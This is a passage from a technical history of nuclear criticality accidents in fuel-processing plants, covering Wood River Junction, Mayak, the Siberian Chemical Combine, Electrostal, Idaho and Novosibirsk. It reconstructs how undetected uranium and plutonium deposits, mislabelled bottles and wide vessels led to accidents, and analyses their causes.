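Apart from the label, Peabody had few clues to what was in the bottle. The two liquids had similar densities, so a full bottle of either weighed about the same, and trichloroethane contaminated with uranium was also yellowish. Investigators found the label on the floor near the cart he had used. No one knows whether he read it, or whether it had already fallen off.

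The labelling system had been getting worse for months. Solvent on the bottles stopped gummed labels and tape from sticking, so staff attached paper tags with rubber bands, but the tags came off easily. To save tags, operators crossed out the last entry and wrote a new one below, up to six or seven times. The tag on Bottle Y had probably been reused this way. When Division of Compliance inspectors showed another operator a photograph of it, he said he had started that tag earlier in the week for a different liquid, a filtrate that usually contained little uranium.

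Smith told the inspectors that Peabody had spoken to him shortly before the accident about mislabelled bottles. Smith had replied that they would take samples later, and that he would analyse them if he had time. An operator who has found wrong labels has less reason to trust a correct one, but also more reason to wait for an analysis. The plant's written procedures required operators to treat unanalysed material as if it were loaded with uranium.

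Allison and colleagues concluded that the existing controls would have prevented the accident if staff had followed them rigorously, and that training was adequate. They were right about the controls in a narrow sense, because analysing Bottle Y would have stopped Peabody. But supervisors had approved the use of the tank, and their limit was so informal that Smith remembered it as 1,000 parts per million instead of 800. The company and the inspectors disagree about training. Allison and colleagues wrote that the operators had taken tests on the technical procedures, but the inspectors found that the programme didn't test their knowledge of procedures or equipment.

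The inspectors found no security over stored uranium and no system for releasing material to operators. Locking up the few concentrated bottles, or using a different kind of bottle for them, would have forced the operator to notice what he was taking. Keeping all uranium out of the wide tank, as the licence required, would have prevented the accident even if he had not noticed. Telling operators to read labels more carefully would have been a weaker remedy.

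### The second excursion

About an hour and three-quarters after the accident, Smith and the superintendent, Richard Holthaus, went in to drain the tank into narrow containers. Smith waited at the doorway, about 4.5 metres away. Holthaus took the empty bottle out of the tank, switched off the stirrer and walked past Smith towards the stairs. At about that moment the tank had another excursion, and neither man noticed. The alarm was still sounding from the first excursion and could not register another while the radiation stayed above its trigger level.

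The stirrer had kept the tank subcritical by distorting the liquid's surface, which let more neutrons escape. Nakache and Shapiro estimated that the tank was about one dollar below critical with the stirrer running, and that switching it off added about 2.5 dollars as the surface flattened. At Los Alamos in 1958, starting a stirrer had set off the reaction, because the effect of stirring depends on how the liquid lies in the tank.

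The men's doses, about 100 rad for Smith and 60 rad for Holthaus, were much higher than their reported movements could explain. Neutrons had also activated silver coins in Holthaus's pocket and indium foils in both men's badges. In August Allison and colleagues supposed that the tank had still been critical, at a steady low power, when the men arrived. Nakache and Shapiro rejected this in November, mainly because Smith had received more neutrons than Holthaus. If the tank had been running steadily, Holthaus should have received more, because he had stood within 30 cm of it. A brief burst after he had left the room would explain the difference, because by then a hollow concrete wall partly shielded him, while Smith was still in the doorway.

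They also calculated that a steady reaction strong enough to account for Holthaus's neutron exposure would have produced gamma radiation of about 8,500 roentgens an hour at the tank, but Holthaus had measured only a few hundred. Their case for a second excursion of 2 to 3 × 10^16 fissions is therefore strong. The reactivity calculation alone could not have established it, because the uncertainty in the amount of uranium was enough to change k by about 1%, or more than a dollar.

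The men then found that solids had blocked the drain. Holthaus went back upstairs and restarted the stirrer, which cleared the blockage and helped keep the tank subcritical while it emptied.

### Siberian Chemical Combine, 13 December 1978

The only processing accident with solid metal happened at the Siberian Chemical Combine, where operators handled plutonium ingots in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure with built-in gloves. The operators only had to know how many ingots were in each stainless steel container, which required no sampling or laboratory analysis.

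*Siberian Chemical Combine criticality accident, 1978* (Johnston 2005) describes how one operator, against procedures, asked another to help him move ingots between containers to speed up the work. Working unattended, the second operator mistakenly put two ingots into the same container. The first operator came back and added two more.

To reach the critical mass of a plutonium sphere, four ingots would have to average at least 1.5 to 2.5 kg each, depending on what surrounded them, and more in a less compact arrangement. Each man knew what he had moved himself but was wrong about what the other had done. Counting the ingots in the container before adding any would have corrected the mistake, but a container with room for only the permitted number would have prevented overloading even if no one remembered to count. Following the rule against sharing the job would also have helped, because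 an operator working alone would have put every ingot there himself.

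## 1957 to 1997: deposits that built up inside equipment

In six other processing accidents, unlike the one in 1978, uranium or plutonium collected out of easy view inside equipment that staff believed held little or none. It came from the ordinary process stream and in most cases built up a little at a time. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that some of these losses were too gradual for the accounting methods of the day to detect, but that staff could have found the deposits by inspecting, cleaning or measuring the equipment.

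### How small losses become a critical mass

A material balance compares the amount of fissile material that enters a piece of equipment with the amount that leaves. The two figures never match exactly, because every weighing, volume reading and analysis has some error. Plants therefore accept a difference up to a set tolerance, so a real loss smaller than that looks like a measurement error.

In an invented example, a plant processes 90% enriched uranium in batches of 800 g and accepts a difference of up to 5% in each batch's material balance. If the equipment retains 40 g from every batch, each balance is just within the tolerance. Each balance also has a random error of about 16 g, or 2%.

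| Batches since the last cleaning | Uranium left in the equipment (g) | Uranium-235 in it (g) | Typical random error in the summed balances (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| 10 | 400 | 360 | 51 |
| 23 | 920 | 828 | 77 |
| 85 | 3,400 | 3,060 | 148 |

After 23 batches the deposit exceeds 800 g of uranium-235, roughly the minimum critical mass, although every batch has passed its check.

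Adding the differences together would expose the loss. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of batches, while the retained uranium grows in proportion to the number of batches. After 23 batches, the summed balance would be short by 920 g, about 12 times its typical random error. This works less well if the measurements have a constant bias. A method that measured the uranium going in as 2% too high would add a false loss of 16 g per batch, or 368 g over 23 batches, which would look the same in the sum as a real deposit.

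A percentage tolerance also allows larger losses as a plant processes more material, while the critical mass stays the same. A material balance accurate to half a percent could miss 5 kg of uranium in a plant that handles a tonne.

### Mayak, 21 April 1957

The 800 g batch and the 5% tolerance in the example come from the rules at Mayak in 1957. Operators there purified 90% enriched uranium by mixing uranyl nitrate solution with oxalic acid, which turned the uranium into solid uranyl oxalate. A vacuum then drew the liquid through a cloth filter, leaving the solids on the cloth. The liquid, called the filtrate, collected in a horizontal 100-litre vessel 45 cm wide.

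Some uranium always stayed dissolved, and the amount depended on the temperature and acidity of the liquid. Operators controlled the temperature only by heating the mixture for about 10 minutes, without a thermometer. If the liquid was too hot or too acidic when it reached the filter, it carried extra uranium through the cloth. As the filtrate cooled in the receiving vessel, more uranyl oxalate came out of solution and hardened into a thin crust on the lower walls. McLaughlin and colleagues report that investigators also suspected that small defects in the cloth let solids through.

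The operators could start a new batch if the previous balance agreed to within 5%. Otherwise they had to clean out the vessels. The plant also had a cleaning schedule, but apparently no limit on the number of batches between cleanings, and nobody kept a running total of the uranium left behind.

Two months before the accident, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning with an acid rinse, which was faster and exposed workers to less contamination. The operators could not easily look inside the vessel to check whether the acid was removing the crust. If the whole deposit formed in those two months, the vessel retained about 57 g of uranium a day, or 14 g in each six-hour shift. Even if a shift processed only one 300 g batch, that loss would have been within the tolerance.

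Radiation staff routinely checked for uranium build-up with gamma-ray instruments held outside the glovebox. They reported no increase before the accident, so a normal reading was poor evidence that the vessel was clean.

On 21 April, during what seemed a routine filtration, the operator saw the filter cloth bulge upwards. Gas burst out and threw some of the solids onto the glovebox floor. The operator put them back into the filter by hand and began to feel ill within seconds. The reaction continued for about 10 minutes and stopped once it had forced enough solution out of the receiving vessel. The room had no criticality alarm, and the operators had no training in criticality safety. About 15 to 20 minutes after the accident began, a radiation worker called to the scene identified it from the strong gamma radiation around the vessel and ordered everyone out. The operator had received about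 3,000 rad and died 12 days later. Five other people in the room received an estimated 300 rad or more each, developed radiation sickness and recovered.

Staff took the glovebox apart and found 3.06 kg of uranium-235 in the receiving vessel, partly as hard crust and partly as loose, fluffy solids. A batch at the limit would have contained 0.72 kg. Because the deposit was spread along the bottom of the vessel, it could hold nearly three times the 1.09 kg that McLaughlin and colleagues estimate for a critical sphere of the same mixture.

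In *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, Vargo (1999) gives a harsher account of how the plant was run, writing that staff did not clean the equipment regularly, made errors in accounting for uranium, and did not check the condition of the filter. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the operator followed the available procedures and broke no criticality limit. Their later review is probably the better account because the Russian specialist V. V. Frolov co-wrote it, while Vargo worked from notes of a talk by Frolov and the discussion around it. The two sources agree on the amount if Vargo's figure of 3.4 kg for the deposit is the mass of its uranium, since 90% of 3.4 kg is 3.06 kg.

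The plant restarted within days with essentially the same equipment. It added a radiation meter to the glovebox, revised the instructions, improved training and set up experiments to measure the critical dimensions of its vessels. Staff could learn from these measurements how much uranium a vessel would need to become critical, but not how much had already collected in it.

### Mayak, 7 September 1962

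The accident at Mayak five years later is the clearest example of one caused by solid plutonium that stayed behind in equipment. A material balance could have prevented it, because the plutonium shortfall was much too large to be a measurement error.

The plant recovered plutonium from sand, slag and crucibles left over from making metal. It had no practical way to measure the plutonium in each can of residue, so staff took it to be 1% of the weight, the average of past batches. A normal charge of five cans, at about 5 kg each, would count as 250 g of plutonium. The average came from analysing the solutions in which earlier batches had dissolved, so it would have left out any plutonium that failed to dissolve.

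The mass limit allowed for the usual variation from batch to batch. But in the days before the accident, researchers at the plant had been testing a new way to make ingots by melting briquettes of metal shavings. This produced residue much richer in plutonium, so its plutonium content could not be estimated from past figures for ordinary residues. Vargo writes that staff did not test the 1% assumption.

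Operators loaded a batch of the rich residue, containing 318 g of plutonium, into a dissolving tank 45 cm wide. The solution they later drew off contained only 11 g, so more than 96% of the plutonium was still in the tank. This yield was very small even if they believed the batch held much less than 318 g. But they loaded another batch, containing 352 g.

These two batches would have left 659 g in the tank, but staff later recovered 1,324 g, about three times the limit. At least another 665 g must therefore have gone in. The records are incomplete, but McLaughlin and colleagues think the operators probably added more residue, and with it more plutonium, to neutralise excess acid, a normal way to adjust the solution.

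The operators finally neutralised the liquid with ammonia solution, switched off the heater and stirrer, and let the solids settle. About three hours later, at 12:15 a.m., the criticality alarm sounded. Staff then worked from a room 30 metres away. They heated and stirred the mixture, which lowered its reactivity, but switching both the heater and stirrer off again caused another excursion at 1:10 a.m. The third and largest came at 1:55 a.m., while they were still trying to drain the tank. After that they kept the mixture hot and moving until they could empty the tank. Nobody received a significant dose, perhaps because the operators had been on a break when the first excursion occurred.

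The tank held 933 g of plutonium in solution and another 391 g in 660 g of solids at the bottom, making the solids 59% plutonium. The solids were what the acid had left of the residue, so the original material may have been less rich in plutonium, but the 1% average was clearly useless for judging what was in the tank.

The other accidents in which solids built up, at Mayak in 1957, Electrostal in 1965 and Novosibirsk in 1997, all involved uranium. In several of the plutonium accidents, the plutonium had collected in solvent instead. Four cases are too few to show that uranium is more likely than plutonium to form dangerous deposits.

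### Vacuum pumps at the Siberian Chemical Combine and Electrostal

At Mayak, the uranium and plutonium collected in vessels used in the recovery process. In two other Russian accidents, uranium escaped into vacuum equipment that was supposed to handle little more than air.

The Siberian Chemical Combine enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas. Part of the gas, at 22.6% enrichment, went through a purification stage where cold cylinders froze out the hexafluoride and let impurities such as air and hydrogen fluoride pass through. A vacuum pump at the far end removed the air. Traces of hexafluoride normally reached the pump and collected in its oil. Staff changed the oil about every 15 days, mainly because it grew heavier and made the pump less efficient. By then it held around 20 g of uranium per litre.

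On 1 July 1961, equipment failures halved the supply of liquid nitrogen used for cooling. Staff began pouring nitrogen into the five main cylinders by hand, near the thermometers, which then read lower than the temperature in the rest of the cylinder. Against procedures, they stopped cooling three other cylinders. More hexafluoride passed through without freezing. On 10 July, an air leak elsewhere in the plant forced staff to send more gas through this stage, and the uranium in the oil increased much faster. The schedule of changing the oil every 15 days had been adequate only for the usual rate of buildup.

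At 4:45 a.m. on 14 July, a small excursion in the vacuum pump's oil reservoir set off a radiation alarm in the room with the cold cylinders. A radiation control officer measured an average of 9 milliroentgens an hour and checked all the equipment in the room, but could not find the source. He did not check the pump or the holding vessels in the next room, because nobody suspected them of containing much uranium, so the survey missed a chance to correct that mistaken belief about the pump. Within 15 minutes the radiation had fallen by more than 90%, and he allowed work to resume. Vargo reports that staff thought it was a false alarm.

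At 7:30 a.m. an operator started the pump from the control panel and walked towards it to open a valve. The pump forced oil into the central pipe of its reservoir, which made the uranium critical again. The operator was about half a metre away and saw a flash of light. He received about 200 rad and had mild radiation sickness.

Investigators drained 43 litres of oil from the reservoir and measured 173 g of uranium per litre, nearly nine times the usual level at an oil change. This implies 1.7 kg of uranium-235, but the measurement was uncertain by 30 to 40%. A simplified reconstruction by McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that the oil needed more uranium-235 than this to become critical, so the true amount was probably towards the top of the range. Vargo gives a figure of about 400 g per litre, which is well above that range.

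The Electrostal fuel plant near Moscow turned uranium hexafluoride into powdered uranium oxide, and a vacuum carried the powder from one hopper to another. Two cloth filters between the second hopper and the pump, which used water as a seal, were meant to keep uranium out of the vacuum system. Until October 1965 the uranium was enriched to 2%. The plant then stopped for three days, cleaned the system, replaced both filters and the water, and restarted on 22 October with uranium enriched to 6.5%. Staff had planned to add a third filter because of the higher enrichment, but did not install it in time.

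By 3 November, 12 days later, the primary filter was missing and the flanges did not hold the secondary filter fully in place. Investigators never found out how long the filters had been like this. Procedures required operators to look at the secondary filter every shift, but to open the primary only if the secondary was too clogged to see through. If powder was leaking around the edge of the loose filter, the cloth might have stayed fairly clear, and nobody would have had to check that the primary was there.

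Staff also had to send a sample of the pump water for uranium analysis every shift. There were four shifts a day, so they should have taken more than 40 samples after the restart, but they took none. The laboratory normally returned results in about an hour and a half.

Oxide powder collected in a 300-litre water vessel attached to the pump. On 3 November, after the vacuum had been switched off, the powder slowly settled towards the bottom and became critical. The excursion was small, at 10^16 fissions or fewer, and the highest dose was probably no more than 3.4 rem. Recovery workers broke the vessel's glass level gauge with a long rod and let the liquid run into shallow trays.

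They collected 5.1 kg of uranium in the liquid and another 51 kg when they opened the vessel eight days later. A further 13.9 kg had reached the heat exchanger and connecting pipes. The 56 kg in the vessel contained 3.65 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 1.1 kg it would have contained at the old enrichment of 2%. The change of fuel had made a leak of the same size much more dangerous, just as the plant stopped checking the water.

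### Idaho, 17 October 1978

In the 1978 accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, uranium built up in solution in a wide section of equipment while it was running. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the plant had fitted a grid of neutron-absorbing borated steel in the wide part of a different piece of equipment, the evaporator, after its 1961 accident. Wilson and Jensen's *Reflections on the 1978 ICPP Criticality Accident* describes the 1978 accident as the last in a US nuclear fuel plant.

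Solvent extraction at the plant took place in a series of tall columns. The solvent carried the uranium from the extraction column into a scrubbing column, where a clean aqueous solution washed out any fission products left from the used fuel.

That solution contained aluminium nitrate, which kept the uranium in the solvent. At the intended aluminium nitrate concentration of 0.75 molar, the scrubbing liquid took up only about 0.15 g of uranium per litre. The plant sent this liquid back to the extraction column to avoid losing the uranium. But below about 0.5 molar, increasing amounts of uranium moved from the solvent into the scrubbing liquid.

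A simplified calculation shows why this was dangerous. Let F be the amount of new uranium arriving each hour, and f the fraction of the uranium entering the scrubbing column that returns to the extraction column. If the extraction column puts all the returned uranium back into the solvent, the total entering the scrubbing column, X, eventually settles at

X = F + fX, which gives X = F / (1 − f)

In normal operation, the solvent entered the scrubbing column with about 1 g of uranium per litre and left with 0.9 g, so f was about 0.1 and X was only 11% larger than F. If f rises to 0.9, X becomes ten times F. As f approaches 1, uranium keeps entering the loop but hardly any leaves. Testing the waste from the extraction column would not necessarily reveal the problem, because that column was still capturing the uranium and returning it to the scrubbing column.

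For about a month before the accident, a faulty valve leaked water into the 13,400-litre tank where staff prepared the aluminium nitrate. Samples from the smaller tank that fed the column measured 0.7 molar on 15 September and 0.47 molar on 27 September. A sample taken the day after the accident measured 0.084 molar, about a ninth of the intended strength.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe several checks that could have revealed the leak or the dilution:

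| Check | Why it did not prevent the accident |
|---|---|
| Density alarm on the preparation tank | It did not work |
| Density recorder and alarm on the feed tank | The plant's drawings included them, but nobody had installed them |
| Chart of the liquid level in the preparation tank | The recorder ran out of paper on 29 September, and nobody replaced it until after the accident |
| Sampling the solution before each transfer to the feed tank | Operators were using an old procedure that did not require it |
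| Volume transferred to the feed tank | It was significantly more than should have been available, but nobody noticed |

The leak was so slow that, even with paper in the recorder, someone would have had to compare several days of the chart to see it. The operators as a group were also much less experienced than they had been two years earlier.

In 1974, safety analysts recognised that dilute aluminium nitrate could lead to criticality, but they wrongly assumed that the flow of scrubbing solution would also have to stop. Dilution alone would therefore have seemed safe. In 1978 the scrubbing solution kept flowing and supplied the liquid that carried uranium back round the loop. McLaughlin and colleagues criticise the analysis for concentrating too much on the physics of keeping the system subcritical and too little on the risk.

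At about 6:30 p.m. on 17 October, staff refilled the feed tank with the diluted solution. By 8 p.m. the operator was having trouble controlling the scrubbing column. He reduced the pressure to try to correct this, which increased the flow of aqueous liquid back to the extraction column. The column was probably already slightly supercritical, with its rising temperature offsetting the slow addition of uranium. The change in flow brought in uranium faster, and the power rose sharply. At about 8:40 p.m. a radiation monitor on the plant's chimney sounded an alarm.

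The operator shut off the feeds before leaving but did not stop the device that pulsed the liquids up and down in the columns. The continued pulsing probably mixed the contents and ended the reaction, which had produced about 2.7 × 10^18 fissions, twice as many as in the Y-12 drum. Thick shielding protected the staff, and nobody received a significant dose.

The scrubbing column contained an estimated 10 kg of uranium, compared with slightly less than 1 kg in normal operation. *Recovery of ICPP from Criticality Event of October 17, 1978*, the plant's report on emptying it, calculates how much boron would be needed if the material from the column contained 17 kg of uranium-235. The plant later installed duplicate sensors and automatic safety controls, so that a single failed instrument would be less likely to leave operators without a warning.

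### Novosibirsk, 15 May 1997

The scrubbing column at Idaho was wide enough for uranium in it to become critical. At Novosibirsk, uranium collected in two flat vessels that the plant considered safe however full they were.

The Novosibirsk Chemical Concentrates Plant made fuel rods from uranium dioxide and aluminium. Before sealing each rod in its aluminium casing, workers dipped it in sodium hydroxide, water and nitric acid to smooth the surface. This removed a small amount of uranium dioxide. The used liquids drained into a collection vessel 13 cm wide, and a pump sent them through about 100 metres of pipe to two receiver vessels. Each receiver held about 650 litres and was designed to be 3.5 metres high, 2 metres long and only 10 cm thick.

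Because the records showed that everything after the dipping baths had favourable geometry, staff did not measure the uranium in the used liquids or check the pipes and vessels for deposits. The building had no means of measuring the liquids' uranium content. For the annual inventory, the plant treated the building as a single area, so the small amount each batch left in the receivers could not be distinguished from the uncertainty in a much larger total.

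In 1996 staff opened the collection vessel and found a solid deposit weighing 5.5 kg, more than two-thirds of it uranium. Some of this uranium was only 36% enriched, a material the plant had stopped using in about 1986, so the deposit had been forming for over ten years. Staff removed it with nitric acid but did not search the pipes or the receivers, where the same liquids went next. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the failure to search mainly to the criticality limits for the pipes and receivers, which did not require monitoring for uranium. The lack of a requirement was a poor reason not to look further, because the deposit was direct evidence that uranium was settling out of the liquids.

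At 10:55 a.m. on 15 May 1997, less than an hour after an operator had emptied the dipping baths, the criticality alarm sounded. Emergency staff used radiation measurements to trace the reaction to the receivers. They pumped in boric acid solution to absorb neutrons, but another excursion followed at 6:50 p.m. and three more by the next morning. They then decided to circulate a concentrated lithium chloride solution, because lithium chloride dissolves much more readily than boric acid, and waited until after a sixth excursion to start. The lithium chloride ended the reaction permanently. The six excursions together produced only about 5.5 × 10^15 fissions, and nobody received a significant dose.

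After several hours of mixing, the liquid contained 6 g of uranium per litre, or about 7.8 kg in total. According to the design calculations, the pair of vessels needed more than 100 kg of uranium-235 to become critical, at a concentration well above 50 g per litre. The investigators thought that either the vessels contained more uranium than the sample showed or they were not the shape shown in the drawings, and both turned out to be true.

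When the investigators filtered the liquid, its uranium concentration fell to 0.3 g per litre, so nearly all the uranium in it had been solid particles. They then used a gamma-ray detector to map the fission products and found the uranium concentrated in an area of about one square metre at the bottom of each vessel, much of it as a hard crust. In total they recovered 24.4 kg of uranium at an average enrichment of 70%, or 17.1 kg of uranium-235.

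The average enrichment gives a rough idea of the deposit's age. If the deposit was a mixture of only 36% and 90% enriched uranium, then about 9 kg came from the older material and had probably been there since before 1986. The other 15 kg would have collected over the next 11 years. The plant made at most 300 transfers a year, which works out to about 5 g per transfer at that rate.

The investigators also measured the vessels from outside. Internal steel rods were supposed to keep the walls 100 mm apart, but the vessels had bulged. The gap averaged about 117 mm around the deposits and reached 132 mm in places. The crust lay mostly in the bulging areas. The cause remained unknown, but the investigators suspected that the bulging had happened gradually over many years.

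In a flat vessel, a 17 mm difference in thickness has a large effect on k. With the earlier values for M² and the wall correction, the one-group formula for a wide layer of solution gives a k about 13% higher at 117 mm than at 100 mm, and 24% higher at 132 mm. These figures are only approximate for a hard crust, but the increase at the thickest points is about as large as that from surrounding a vessel with a good reflector.

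The plant had also switched to uranium enriched to 90% without consulting the regulator, although the vessels were originally approved for no more than 36%. The vessels were meant to hold a weak solution, but a crust with a density of about 2 g per cubic centimetre had formed inside them. Their favourable geometry depended on the gap between the walls, the enrichment and the form of the uranium, and by 1997 staff were wrong about the gap and the form.

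The plant stayed shut for about three months. It replaced both vessels and began regular checks for uranium deposits and for changes in the vessels' shape.

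## Was the physics right? What the whole accident record shows

In most of the accidents described so far, staff knew roughly how much fissile material would be dangerous but were wrong about what a particular vessel contained. This suggests that they had the physics right but applied it to the wrong configuration. A fair test has to include all 22 processing accidents, because in some the physics might have been wrong, or staff might have known exactly what they had and taken a risk.

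### Comparing the accidents with measured critical masses

If the physics was right and investigators reported the contents correctly, each vessel should have held roughly the amount that experiments show to be critical for that concentration and shape. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) made this comparison for 21 Russian, American and British accidents. The paper, presented shortly before the accident in Japan, concluded that simple hand calculations confirmed the reported conditions were credible. The following year, McLaughlin and colleagues published calculations of this kind in their review and added the Japanese accident.

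They treated the contents of each vessel as a uniform mixture of metal and water. They then divided the mass of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 by a shape factor, which is how many times more material the actual shape needs to go critical than a sphere of the same concentration. For most vessels they read this factor off an experimental curve for cylinders of different proportions. This gave them an estimated critical mass for a sphere, which they could compare with laboratory measurements.

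The Idaho waste tank of 1959 and the Y-12 drum make a useful pair, because both held about 38 g of uranium-235 per litre:

Idaho: 30.9 kg / 25 = 1.24 kg

Y-12: 2.10 kg / 1.4 = 1.50 kg

The tank held 15 times as much uranium-235 as the drum, but in a much flatter layer. After the correction for shape, the two masses differ by only about 20%.

McLaughlin and colleagues judged that 18 of their 21 reconstructions agreed with known critical conditions. In the other three (Mayak in 1953 and 1960, and the Siberian vacuum pump in 1961), the reported mass was too small to be critical in a bare vessel. The calculation ignored neutrons reflected by nearby objects, and the two Mayak results would agree reasonably well if there had been some reflection. The uranium measurement for the pump was uncertain enough to explain that discrepancy. McLaughlin and colleagues did not attempt to reconstruct the Novosibirsk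 accident of 1997 because the vessels and their contents were too poorly described.

This is good evidence against any large unknown effect, and McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physical phenomenon in any of the accidents. But the method is too coarse to show whether a vessel was just below or just above critical. Some of the agreement also comes from the assumptions used. Callihan and Thomas chose their figures for the Y-12 drum partly so that it would become critical. For the Idaho evaporator of 1961, nobody knew how much solution had entered the wide head, and the reconstruction assumes that all 40 litres did. For Wood River Junction it uses 41 litres, although the same review reports 51 litres in the tank at the first excursion. The smaller figure is close to what remained after a fifth of the liquid had splashed out.

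The accident reports rarely give the wall thickness, the surroundings or the strength of the acid in enough detail for a computer model. Both *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* and the later review therefore rejected detailed neutron modelling. The 2024 computer models of the Windscale vessel showed that this was too pessimistic for that accident.

### What people knew in each accident

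The table sorts the 22 accidents by what the people handling the material knew. "Unknown" means they were wrong about its physical state, or had no information about it, and this contributed to the accident. "Rule broken" means they knew the state well enough, but somebody chose to do something that a rule, procedure or licence forbade, or skipped a required step. "Both" means a mistaken belief and a deliberate breach each contributed. A slip, such as misreading a number, does not count as breaking a rule. The classification is this reference's own, based mainly on the accounts by McLaughlin and colleagues.

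| Accident | What people did not know or had wrong | Rule broken | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, March 1953 | Solution already in the receiving vessel | Mass limit; vessels to stay empty | Both |
| Mayak, April 1957 | Uranium crust in the filtrate vessel | – | Unknown |
| Mayak, January 1958 | – | Drain all solution into narrow bottles | Rule broken |
| Y-12, June 1958 | Uranium solution in a "clean" vessel | – | Unknown |
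| Los Alamos, December 1958 | Plutonium-rich solvent layer | Filter each vessel's solids separately | Both |
| Idaho, October 1959 | Solution siphoning into a waste tank | – | Unknown |
| Mayak, December 1960 | True mass, which a false log concealed | Mass limit | Both |
| Idaho, January 1961 | Solution in the evaporator's wide head | – | Unknown |
| Siberian Combine, July 1961 | Uranium in pump oil | Keep three cylinders cold | Both |
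| Hanford, April 1962 | Plutonium in the transfer tank | Leave a valve shut | Both |
| Mayak, September 1962 | Plutonium content of residues | Order and amounts of reagents | Both |
| Siberian Combine, January 1963 | Uranium content, too low by a factor of ten | – | Unknown |
| Siberian Combine, December 1963 | Solvent in a vacuum vessel | – | Unknown |
| Wood River Junction, July 1964 | Contents of a bottle | Keep uranium out of the tank | Both |
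| Electrostal, November 1965 | Oxide powder in pump water | Sample the water every shift | Both |
| Mayak, December 1965 | Uranium content of a batch | Keep rich residues out of the furnaces for poor ones | Both |
| Mayak, December 1968 | Plutonium in a solvent layer | No improvised equipment | Both |
| Windscale, August 1970 | Solvent in the transfer vessel | – | Unknown |
| Idaho, October 1978 | Weak scrubbing solution; uranium in a column | – | Unknown |
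| Siberian Combine, December 1978 | Number of ingots in a container | No sharing of tasks | Both |
| Novosibirsk, May 1997 | Crust inside bulged vessels | Vessels approved only up to 36% enrichment | Both |
| JCO, Japan, September 1999 | – | Use narrow storage columns | Rule broken |

People were wrong about the physical state in 20 of the 22 accidents, and somebody broke a rule in 14. The count of broken rules is less certain, because the accident reports seldom record what operators were thinking. At Wood River Junction, at Novosibirsk and in the 1965 accident at Mayak, the people responsible may not have realised they were breaking a rule. Leaving out those three cases would reduce the 14 to 11 but would not change the 20.

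In some of the "both" cases, such as Los Alamos, the false belief made the breach seem harmless. But better information might not have prevented the breaches at Mayak. The engineer who broke the mass limit there in 1960 knew the right figure, and the operators in 1953 were already planning to exceed their limit.

### Evidence against the simple claim

In the two accidents marked "rule broken", people misjudged the physics. At Mayak in January 1958, experimenters measuring critical masses knew the concentration of their uranium solution. But they unbolted and lifted a partly drained vessel, which changed the liquid's shape and let their bodies reflect neutrons into it. At JCO, a fuel company in Tokai-mura, operators knew the size of their batches but poured nearly seven of them into one wide vessel. The licence specified narrow columns, but these were awkward to drain.

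The first of these accidents killed three people and the second killed two, five of the nine deaths in the record. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the Mayak team did not appreciate how strongly the reactivity of a shallow layer depends on its shape. They also describe a weak understanding of criticality at every level of JCO, where staff did not realise that solution well below critical in the narrow columns could be supercritical in the wide vessel. By 1999 physicists had understood both effects for decades, but the people involved had never learned them.

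*Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American criticality specialists of the NCSD Education Committee, attributes all the process accidents to one cause, the unintended accumulation of too much material. That explanation does not fit the January 1958 accident at Mayak, where the experimenters had just been removing solution.

Before 1957, according to McLaughlin and colleagues, Soviet specialists also had no directly applicable experimental results, so they had to estimate the critical dimensions and masses of their vessels by calculation. Mayak set up its own experiments to fill this gap, and closed them down after the fatal accident two months later. In the United States, the first edition of the *Nuclear Safety Guide*, a handbook of technical guidance and good practice, appeared in 1957.

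The missing data probably had little direct effect on the accidents, because the plants had set their mass limits low enough to prevent them. The vessel held 1.7 times its limit at Mayak in 1953, about three times at Mayak in 1962, about six times in Siberia in January 1963, and about seven times at Mayak in 1965. But operators without measured critical masses could not tell how much of the margin they were using up when they exceeded a limit, and this may have made the limits easier to ignore.

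McLaughlin and colleagues found no accident that investigators had blamed on a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. This is limited evidence that the plants' physics was right, because many of the accidents happened before managers assigned specialists to processing work. At Mayak in 1953, one physicist spent part of his time on criticality safety. JCO's licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event, which was a serious error of analysis even if nobody had made an arithmetic mistake.

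Other errors concerned chemistry. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least four accidents to obscure process conditions and unplanned chemistry, and warn particularly about equipment where organic and aqueous liquids might mix. The 1974 safety analysis at Idaho, for example, was wrong about how uranium would build up. Even a perfect neutron calculation could not have corrected that error, because the amount of uranium is an input to the calculation.

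The claim therefore holds for the neutron physics and for most of the mass limits that plants derived from it, but not for everything the plants needed to know. They also needed correct chemistry and staff who understood why the limits mattered.

### Were wide vessels the real cause?

Another explanation is that the plants' main mistake was using wide vessels for fissile solutions. In a narrow vessel, a wrong figure for the mass would usually have been harmless.

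McLaughlin, later the 2000 review's lead author, took a similar view before the Soviet accidents were widely known. In *Process Criticality Accident Likelihoods, Consequences, and Emergency Planning* (1991), he wrote that all eight accidents reported by then had occurred because material moved from vessels of favourable geometry into unfavourable ones. This explanation fits Y-12, Wood River Junction and the first two Idaho accidents well, but it fits Los Alamos and Windscale poorly, because there the plutonium had collected in wide vessels that were a normal part of the process.

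The broader claim about wide vessels is stronger. Twenty of the 22 accidents happened in equipment wide enough for solution, slurry or contaminated oil to become critical. The exceptions are the 1978 accident, in a container of plutonium ingots, and the Novosibirsk accident, in flat vessels that had bulged. Wide vessels also help explain the January 1958 and JCO accidents, where people knew what material they had.

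But a wide vessel does not explain why an accident happened when it did, after months or years of safe operation. In 18 of the accidents, staff were wrong about material that became critical in a wide vessel. Most of these would probably not have happened in a narrow vessel, and many would not have happened if staff had known what the vessel held. Wide vessels and ignorance were both causes, and the practical question is which one a plant could remove more reliably.

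Controlling a vessel's shape is usually more reliable than controlling its contents. A plant can measure the vessel's width at installation, whereas the contents may change several times a day. A narrow vessel also protects operators when a log is false or someone telephones the result for the wrong sample. Even so, the narrow vessels at Y-12 did not prevent an accident once solution had drained into an ordinary drum, and the vessels at Novosibirsk no longer had the safe shape described in the records. McLaughlin and colleagues warn against complacency for this reason.

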